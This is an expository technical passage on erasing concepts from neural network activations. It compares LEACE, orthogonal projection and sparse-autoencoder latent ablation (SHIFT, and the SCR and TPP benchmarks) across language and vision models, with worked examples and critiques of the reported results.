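The order in which erasers are fitted matters because an edit at one layer changes the class means at the next. Suppose the means at layer 2 differ along (1, 0) in the untouched model, but along (1, 1) after an edit at layer 1. An eraser fitted to the untouched model would project out (1, 0) and leave a difference along (0, 1). Fitting each eraser after the earlier layers have been edited ensures that it removes the difference actually present.

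Belrose and colleagues scrubbed part-of-speech tags from seven language models of the LLaMA and Pythia families. They fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), labelled by an automatic tagger, and tested them on about 4.2 million more. The table gives the loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. SAL is the full-rank version of the orthogonal eraser described earlier, and the last column is for a predictor that uses only each token's frequency.

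| Model | Untouched | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
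| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

*LEACE* concludes that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech, and that SAL would have exaggerated this reliance. It calls LEACE's interventions more "surgical", meaning that they come closer to removing only the concept.

The comparison with SAL supports the relative claim, since LEACE did less damage in all seven models. But after LEACE, three of the four Pythia models did worse than the predictor that ignores context. Losing information about part of speech cannot explain this, because a model with no information about the context could still predict tokens by their frequency. At least 0.54 of the 2.58 bits that scrubbing added for Pythia 12B must therefore have another cause. The most likely cause is that the frozen layers produce confident but wrong predictions when they receive activations unlike those in training.

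The same thing may have happened in the LLaMA models, whose losses stayed below the baseline. The increase in loss therefore does not cleanly measure how much a model relies on part of speech. LEACE makes the smallest edit at each layer given the edits before it, but there is no proof that a sequence of such edits changes the final output as little as possible.

The random control removes as many directions as the concept occupies, but random directions contain little of the activations' variance. In LLaMA 7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, 17 random directions contain about 0.4% of it on average. The control is therefore weak evidence that the damage came from removing the concept rather than from the size of the edit. A control that moved the activations as far as LEACE does would be a better test.

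According to the paper, scrubbing still needs much more validation, including tests on narrower concepts that check whether behaviour changes in the expected ways.

### Norm growth

In early scrubbing experiments with LEACE, the activations at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed, which never happened with SAL. *LEACE* attributes this to the method's oblique projection, which can lengthen a vector, unlike SAL's orthogonal projection. In the original four-point example, LEACE maps every point (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₁), so (1, 0) becomes (1, 1) and its length grows by 41%.

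The solution was to blend the LEACE matrix P with an orthogonal projection Q that removes the same concept directions:

$$P' = \alpha P + (1-\alpha)\,Q.$$

The blend still guards the concept, because P and Q both send the cross-covariance to zero, and so does any weighted average of them. Belrose and colleagues compare the total variance of the activations before and after applying P. If P would increase it, they choose the weight α so that the total stays the same. The resulting edit is larger than LEACE's but no larger than the orthogonal projection's. They report that the blend stopped the divergence.

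LEACE's derivation suggests that the oblique projection alone did not cause the divergence. LEACE writes each coordinate as a weighted sum of uncorrelated variables and sets some of the weights to zero. This can only reduce the coordinate's variance, so the total variance of the data used for the fit can't increase except through numerical error. In the four-point example, the mean squared length falls from 3 to 2 even though some points move farther from the origin. The divergence probably came from numerical error or from activations unlike those in the fit. For example, the four-point map sends (10, 0) to (10, 10), but the fit included no points like (10, 0).

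### Suppressing one French latent

Sparse features allow a more specific behavioural test. *Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* (2026) reports that ablating a single French latent in Gemma 3 suppressed the model's production of French but didn't impair its comprehension of French or its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The paper concludes that such interventions change what the model tends to output while leaving its knowledge in place.

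In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) had earlier interpreted a similar effect as the loss of a capability. They ranked latents by how much more active each was in one language than in nine others, then projected the decoder directions of the top two out of the activations in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. This made the models much worse at predicting text in that language and affected the other languages far less.

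The two results are compatible because predicting the next word of a French text tests production. A model that understood the text perfectly but strongly preferred to continue in English would also do badly. Deng and colleagues found that putting a Spanish phrase before a French or Korean noun made the Spanish latents more active on that noun. These latents therefore respond partly to the language of the surrounding text, which is useful for choosing the language of the next word.

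Testing a single latent also cannot show everything that a concept's latents do. In some layers, ablating the top two French latents together raised the loss on French text by more than the sum of their separate effects. In six layers, the second French latent was also one of the top two for Spanish, so ablating it also harmed Spanish.

None of this shows whether French has been erased in the sense of linear guardedness. A model can stop writing French while a probe still easily detects French input, since ablation can leave information in other latents and in the reconstruction error. Intact comprehension does not prove that such a probe would succeed, because a model might keep the meanings of French words without keeping a linearly readable label for the language. To find out, researchers would have to train new probes to detect the language from the ablated activations and from activations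 in later layers.

### Partial suppression

Ablation need not set a latent to zero. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* calls its graded alternative Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP). With f as a latent's strength and c₁, …, c_k as the possible concepts, the new strength is

$$\tilde f = \big(1-\pi(f)\big)\,f, \qquad \pi(f) = \frac{p(f \mid c_{\text{target}})}{\sum_{m} p(f \mid c_m)}.$$

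If a strength of 4 gives a probability of 0.9 for the target concept, APP reduces the strength to 0.4. It leaves strengths far from the target concept's average unchanged, because probability estimates there are unreliable.

The experiments compared APP with full ablation of the latents most active for a concept, and with AURA, which weakens each latent by a fixed factor. The main scores are the drop in accuracy or confidence on the target concept minus the average drop on other concepts. The results below are for news topics, using one of the Gemma 2 2B autoencoders. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text.

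| Method | Accuracy score | Confidence score | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| APP | 0.601 | 0.442 | 0.230 |
| AURA | 0.577 | 0.367 | 0.592 |
| Full ablation | 0.602 | 0.006 | 4.763 |

Full ablation matched APP on accuracy here, but it lowered confidence about equally for all topics and damaged general prediction much more. Across all the autoencoders, it was the worst method in 36 of 40 comparisons of accuracy and confidence, and it always increased perplexity the most. This may be partly because the researchers chose the latents most active for each concept, which are often active for other concepts too.

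These scores measure how selectively a method changes the model's answers. An accuracy score of 0.6 could mean a drop of 60 points on the target and none elsewhere, or 80 points on the target and 20 elsewhere, so it doesn't show whether the model can still recognise the target at all. APP also deliberately leaves part of the latents' contribution in the activations. That makes it less disruptive than full ablation, but a new probe could use what remains.

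## Removing spurious correlations with sparse features, and comparisons with linear erasure

Sparse ablation has its clearest advantage over linear erasure when an unwanted concept coincides with the task label in all the available data. In the biographies described earlier, where all the professors are male and all the nurses are female, LEACE would erase gender and profession together. Marks and colleagues used those biographies to test SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), in which a person inspects the latents that drive a classifier and removes the ones irrelevant to the task.

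### The SHIFT procedure

They drew two sets of texts from the biographies. The ambiguous set contains only male professors and female nurses. The balanced set contains equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. SHIFT uses only the ambiguous set, and the balanced set serves to score the result. The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a profession classifier on the ambiguous set. It averages Pythia-70M's activations over all the tokens of a biography, at the next-to-last layer, and applies a logistic probe. The language model itself stays frozen.
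2. Estimate how much ablating each latent would change the log-probability of the correct profession, and keep the latents with large effects. This left 67 latents, from autoencoders at many points in the model.
3. Have a person judge whether each latent is relevant to profession, from the texts that activate it most and the words whose probabilities its ablation changes most. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant.
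4. Set those 55 latents to zero while the model runs, and apply the classifier to the result.
5. Optionally, retrain the probe on the ambiguous set with the ablation in place.

The estimate in step 2 refines the earlier attribution formula by averaging the gradient over ten points between a latent's actual strength and zero, because a single gradient often underestimates effects in the early layers.

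One of the ablated latents fires on female-related words in women's biographies and makes words such as "husband" and "née" more likely. Another, which was kept, fires on "nurse" and "RN". Most latents in this classifier were easy to interpret. Machine learning researchers rated the 30 most influential ones at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability on average, compared with 36.0 for the 30 most influential neurons.

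### Accuracy on balanced biographies

Marks and colleagues compared SHIFT with several alternatives. Concept bottleneck probing replaces each activation with its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and trains a probe on those similarities. The two "skylines" use gender labels from the balanced set to choose the 55 latents or neurons that most affect how well the classifier's output predicts gender. The oracle is a classifier trained on the balanced set. The researchers also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

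The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matches a person's gender if we read "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. The last column shows the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
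| SHIFT, then retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Latent skyline | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Oracle | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT with retraining matched the oracle's average accuracy without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors, but its worst-group accuracy was about three points lower.

The gender column doesn't come from a new probe trained to find gender. Let a be the classifier's profession accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and c its accuracy on the two groups that go against the stereotype. With four equal groups, profession accuracy P and gender accuracy G are

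$$P = \frac{a + c}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a + (1-c)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = P - G + \tfrac12.$$

A gender accuracy of 50% therefore means only that the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of group. By this formula, accuracy on male nurses and female professors rose from 24.5% to 84.5% with SHIFT and to 91.1% after retraining. The oracle reached 93.6%.

The latent skyline's worst-group accuracy doesn't fit its other two figures. If the four groups were equal in size, a worst-group accuracy of 62.9% and an average accuracy of 88.5% would require a gender accuracy of at least 57% or at most 43%. The groups may not have been exactly equal, but this row is poor evidence that latents chosen by a person work better than latents chosen using the gender labels.

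Accuracy on the conflicting groups rose after retraining, even though gender still predicts every label in the ambiguous set and the probe could have relearned the shortcut. The gender signal left in the activations must therefore have been less useful to this probe than the profession signal, but a probe trained on gender labels could still have detected it.

### Spurious correlation removal as a benchmark

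Karvonen and colleagues turned SHIFT into a score for comparing autoencoders, called spurious correlation removal (SCR). They train a biased probe on an ambiguous set, ablate the N latents judged responsible for the unwanted signal, and measure accuracy on a balanced set. The score is

$$S_{\mathrm{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{abl}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}{A_{\mathrm{oracle}} - A_{\mathrm{base}}}.$$

A_base and A_abl are the biased probe's accuracies before and after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the desired concept. A score of 1 means that ablation raised accuracy as much as balanced training would have. On the results above, SHIFT scores 0.86 without retraining and 1.00 with it, compared with 0.69 for concept bottleneck probing and 0.44 for the neuron skyline.

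The score is sensitive to how biased the probe was at the start. If the oracle reaches 95% accuracy, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.03 when the biased probe starts at 60%, and by 0.14 when it starts at 88%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used pairs of classes for which the biased probe was at least 60% accurate on both signals.

To rank latents, they use

$$I_j = (d_j \cdot w)\,\big(\bar f_j^{\,+} - \bar f_j^{\,-}\big),$$

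where w is the probe's weight vector, d_j is the latent's decoder direction, and the last two terms are the latent's average strengths on texts with and without the concept. This is the latent's contribution to the gap between the probe's average scores for the two classes. Linear guardedness requires that gap to be zero for every possible w, while the ranking considers only one.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which stands in for the human judge, agreed moderately with human labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge made little difference to how the autoencoders ranked, since scores with and without it had a correlation of 0.81. Ranking latents with a gender probe instead requires the gender labels that SHIFT was designed to avoid. Someone who has those labels for texts where gender and profession differ could fit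 LEACE.

### Reversed roles in a larger model

On Pythia-70M the biased probe relied mostly on gender, so the benchmark task was to improve profession accuracy by removing gender. On Gemma 2 2B the probe relied mostly on profession, and the researchers reversed the task by ablating profession latents to improve gender accuracy. The table gives the best result from any autoencoder they tested.

| Model and professions | Profession, before | Profession, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
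|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor or nurse | 72% | 91% | 77% | 52% |
| Pythia-70M, architect or journalist | 63% | 88% | 86% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 2B, professor or nurse | 86% | 65% | 64% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B, architect or journalist | 80% | 55% | 69% | 94% |

By the formula for c, the Gemma probe for professors and nurses followed gender in 28% of the conflicting cases before ablation and 68% after. A high score on Gemma can therefore mean that ablation made a classifier more dependent on gender. The score is still suitable for testing whether an autoencoder separates two concepts, but it isn't evidence that the autoencoder would debias a classifier people want to use.

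How much the probe relies on each of the two signals also depends on training details such as batch size. With large batches, the Gemma probe's gender accuracy stayed below 55%, so there was little spurious correlation to remove. Smaller batches produced a more even mixture of the two.

### High scores with the concept intact

SCR does not refit the biased probe after ablation. Karvonen and colleagues define the modified classifier as the original one with the latents removed, and *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) also describes a test without retraining. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) instead describes retraining the classifier on the biased data. Its worked example takes the baseline from biased data (95%) and the best achievable accuracy from balanced data (75%), which would make the denominator negative, so the original definition is safer to follow.

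A small example shows why the frozen probe matters. Let p be +1 for nurses and −1 for professors, and g be +1 for women and −1 for men. Suppose the activation is (2p, 3g, g), so gender appears strongly in one coordinate and weakly in another. In the ambiguous set p and g are always equal, so logistic regression started from zero gives the probe weights proportional to (2, 3, 1). The probe's score is then 4p + 10g, which always has the sign of g.

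Ablating the strong gender coordinate leaves a score of 4p + g, which always has the same sign as p. The probe now classifies every profession correctly, although the third coordinate still encodes everyone's gender. LEACE, fitted with gender labels on the balanced set, removes both gender coordinates.

| Edit | Edited activation | Old probe's profession accuracy | SCR | New linear gender probe | Mean squared edit |
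|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2p, 3g, g) | 50% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| Ablation | (2p, 0, g) | 100% | 1 | 100% | 9 |
| LEACE, balanced data | (2p, 0, 0) | 100% | 1 | 50% | 10 |

Both edits get a perfect score, but only LEACE erases gender. Retraining on the ambiguous set wouldn't reveal the difference, because the new probe's score would again be proportional to 4p + g. So SHIFT's accuracy after retraining doesn't rule out that gender is easy to read from the activations either.

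If we fit LEACE on the ambiguous set instead, it removes the direction (2, 3, 1), and the old probe gives everyone the same score.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs a dataset with two labels that can be made to coincide. Karvonen and colleagues designed targeted probe perturbation (TPP) for any text classification dataset with several classes. They train a probe for each class, ablate the latents most important to class i, and measure the accuracy of every probe. Let A_j be the original accuracy of the probe for class j, and A_{i,j} its accuracy after the ablation for class i. The score compares the intended damage with the side effects:

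$$S_{\mathrm{TPP}} = \underset{i=j}{\operatorname{mean}}\,\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big) \;-\; \underset{i\neq j}{\operatorname{mean}}\,\big(A_j - A_{i,j}\big).$$

If each ablation lowers the accuracy of its own class's probe from 95% to 60% and the accuracy of every other probe by two points, the score is 0.35 − 0.02 = 0.33.

The probes stay frozen here too, so a large drop in accuracy doesn't show that a class has become unreadable. An accuracy of 60% might come from a shift in the probe's scores that refitting its constant term would correct.

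In one sanity check of TPP on Gemma, a randomly initialised autoencoder scored relatively well when no language model judged the latents. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the autoencoder's lack of sparsity, since about 9,000 latents were active at once in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Without a check on interpretability or sparsity, a good TPP score doesn't show that an autoencoder has learned the concepts.

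### Scores by architecture

The benchmark papers compare three common kinds of autoencoder. Standard ones penalise total activation strength, TopK ones keep only the k strongest latents, and JumpReLU ones set every activation below a threshold to zero. Karvonen and colleagues ablated up to 50 latents at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, and TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders beat standard ones on both scores. On SCR, these two kinds did best with 20 to 100 latents active per token.

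They also repeated the original SHIFT setting on Pythia-70M, where the biased probe's profession accuracy was 59%. Ablating latents from standard autoencoders at the embedding and in layers 0 to 4 raised it to 88%. Using a single TopK autoencoder at layer 4 instead raised it to 90%, so the full set of autoencoders was unnecessary.

*SAEBench* (2025) includes both scores alongside tests of probing, unlearning and feature absorption. Results from different papers are hard to compare because the number of ablated latents varies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* gives 10 as the standard number for SCR, while *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) uses 20 for both scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that more latents had to be ablated in larger models before differences between autoencoders became significant, and they know of no principled way to choose the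 number.

### Newer autoencoder designs

A concept such as gender has two sides, but ordinary latents can't have negative strengths, so an autoencoder needs separate latents for "male" and "female". In *AbsTopK*, Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) keep the k strengths with the largest absolute values, so a single latent can be positive for one side and negative for the other, and ablating it removes both. They tested two layers in each of four models, and the ranges below cover both layers.

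| Model | SCR, AbsTopK | SCR, TopK | SCR, JumpReLU | TPP, AbsTopK | TPP, TopK | TPP, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.18–0.23 | 0.14–0.15 | 0.15–0.18 | 0.22–0.28 | 0.19–0.20 | 0.20–0.23 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.20–0.21 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.17 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.14–0.21 | 0.20–0.21 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.20–0.21 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.34–0.42 | 0.29–0.36 | 0.30–0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.32–0.35 | 0.26–0.27 | 0.28–0.29 | 0.36–0.45 | 0.31–0.36 | 0.30–0.39 |

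AbsTopK had the highest score on both measures at every layer. The paper's table gives one value per setting and does not show how much the scores vary between training runs.

At the best SCR value, 0.35, ablation achieved only about a third of the gain from balanced training. SHIFT's equivalent figure of 0.86 came from one pair of professions and 55 hand-picked latents across many parts of the model. The new autoencoders may also have scored lower because they were not sparse enough. On Gemma, they had 230 active latents per token, well above the range that worked best for Karvonen and colleagues.

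In *Aligned Training*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) train autoencoders so that the inner product of each latent's decoder direction and its encoder direction, which determines when the latent fires, equals one. With dictionaries of 65,000 latents, this improved SCR on Pythia-160M at every sparsity level. On Gemma 2 2B, standard training was slightly better when at most 110 latents were active per token, and aligned training was better above that. An autoencoder with more active latents is less selective, so the Gemma result is evidence against Brzozowski and Chung's suggestion that alignment helps more as the autoencoder has to be more selective.

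A sparse autoencoder can score better at finding concepts without scoring better at removing them. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that briefly training standard autoencoders on 15 million more tokens substantially improved their probing scores but noticeably lowered their SCR scores. Removal also depends on how much of the concept is in the latents that aren't ablated.

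A classifier can also use gender through routes other than latents. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeats the SHIFT analysis of the biography classifier with autoencoders trained for a specialised domain. Its diagrams of what influences the classifier still include both latents and reconstruction errors, and a person can't interpret an error term or judge its relevance.

### Image classifiers with three erasers

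Neither Marks and colleagues nor Karvonen and colleagues tested LEACE or INLP. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* applies both LEACE and a form of sparse ablation to the same classifiers, along with the orthogonal eraser described earlier. The researchers translated image embeddings into the space of CLIP, a model that embeds images and text together. They erased concepts there and translated the result back.

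The sparse method, SPLiCE, represents an image's embedding as a sum of a few concept vectors with non-negative weights. The vectors come from text captions, so no autoencoder is trained. To erase a concept, SPLiCE sets its weight to zero and rebuilds the embedding from the remaining concepts. Unlike SAE ablation, this discards the reconstruction error, which removes one source of leakage but also changes the embedding even when no concept is erased. This change alone often altered the VGG19 classifiers' predictions, so the researchers dropped SPLiCE for them.

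They used the erasers to search for contrastive explanations. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of concepts whose erasure changes the classifier's prediction. The table gives the average number of explanations found per image when the search reuses explanations across images.

| Classifier and behaviour | Orthogonal | SPLiCE | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, cars recognised | 1,601.7 | 56.2 | 167.3 |
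| ResNet18, trucks misclassified | 45.8 | 25.9 | 52.2 |
| VGG19, cats recognised | 336.8 | Not used | 80.9 |
| VGG19, lakes mistaken for pasture | 665.0 | Not used | 36.6 |

A larger number of explanations doesn't mean better erasure, because an eraser that disturbs embeddings more will change more predictions, and so produce more explanations, whether or not it removes the right concept. The counts also depend on the eraser's speed. LEACE yielded no explanations of the opposite kind, which are sets of concepts that are enough to preserve a prediction when all the others are erased. The researchers attribute this to the slow calculation LEACE needs for every combination of concepts, since each run was limited to ten hours.

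They fitted LEACE on only 500 images. Standard CLIP embeddings have at least 512 coordinates. For 512 coordinates and a concept present in half the images, the rough upper limit derived earlier is an AUROC of 0.92 for a linear score on new images. The experiment therefore compares the erasers as tools for explaining predictions, and we can't use it to tell which hides a concept better.

### Labels, leakage and task accuracy

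Without a test that measures both leakage and task accuracy on the same texts, a comparison has to combine the proofs with separate experiments. Retraining on balanced data is a useful baseline because it corrects the classifier without editing activations.

| | Sparse ablation | LEACE | Balanced retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Profession labels and a judge, or gender labels | Gender labels, on texts where gender and profession differ | Profession labels, on texts from all four groups |
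| New linear probe for gender | May succeed | Can't beat a constant prediction under a convex loss, on the fitting data | Succeeds as before |
| Profession accuracy | 88.5%, or 93.1% after refitting (SHIFT) | Loses linear signal that overlaps with gender | 93.0% (SHIFT's oracle) |
| Distortion | No minimum, but no change where no chosen latent fires | Smallest of any affine map that guards gender | None |
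| Interpretability | A person can read each latent | One direction containing every average difference | No removed features to inspect |

LEACE's accuracy on the BERT biographies, where a refitted classifier lost 1.2 points, isn't comparable with the figures for SHIFT because it comes from a different model, a task with 28 professions, and training data that included men and women in every profession.

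The closest numerical comparison between sparse latents and a supervised direction concerns steering, which pushes a model towards a behaviour instead of erasing a concept. Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK latents with the difference between class means, which is the direction mean projection removes. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, steering at layer 18 raised Qwen3-4B's safety score from 17.0 to 81.3 with a latent and to 80.6 with the mean difference. Across two layers in each of two models, the methods differed by at most one point on both HarmBench and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. So a good latent can steer as well as a direction computed from labels, but these scores don't measure how much of a concept a probe could still recover.

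### When to prefer each method

The case for sparse ablation is strongest when no one can collect examples that separate the concept from the task. Marks and colleagues argue that unintended signals are a problem because they are unintended, and that a remedy shouldn't require them to be weaker predictors than the intended ones. One of their examples is a dataset in which each class comes from a different source. They also cite a concern that, when language models are trained on human feedback, an overseer's approval and desirable behaviour may predict the training reward equally well.

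A supporter of linear erasure could reply that SHIFT gives its user no way to check the result without a balanced dataset. Marks and colleagues knew it had worked because they had a balanced set to test it on. Without one, the user has to trust that the judge recognised every gender latent and that little of the gender signal was in the reconstruction error.

LEACE is the better choice for someone who publishes embeddings or passes them to other teams. That person can't foresee which probes others will train, and success with one profession classifier is no evidence of success with other probes. LEACE's guarantee at least covers the linear ones.

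Someone with one classifier to repair and labelled biographies from all four groups may need neither method. Training a new probe on balanced data is simple, and in the SHIFT experiment no method beat it by more than a tenth of a point on average. LEACE is more useful when the embeddings have other uses or when there are no task labels.

A researcher who has only a few biographies of male nurses and female professors may do better to use them for checking an ablation than for training. With a hundred of them, the researcher could estimate SHIFT's 84.5% accuracy on these groups to within about seven points, which is enough to distinguish it from the original classifier's 24.5%.
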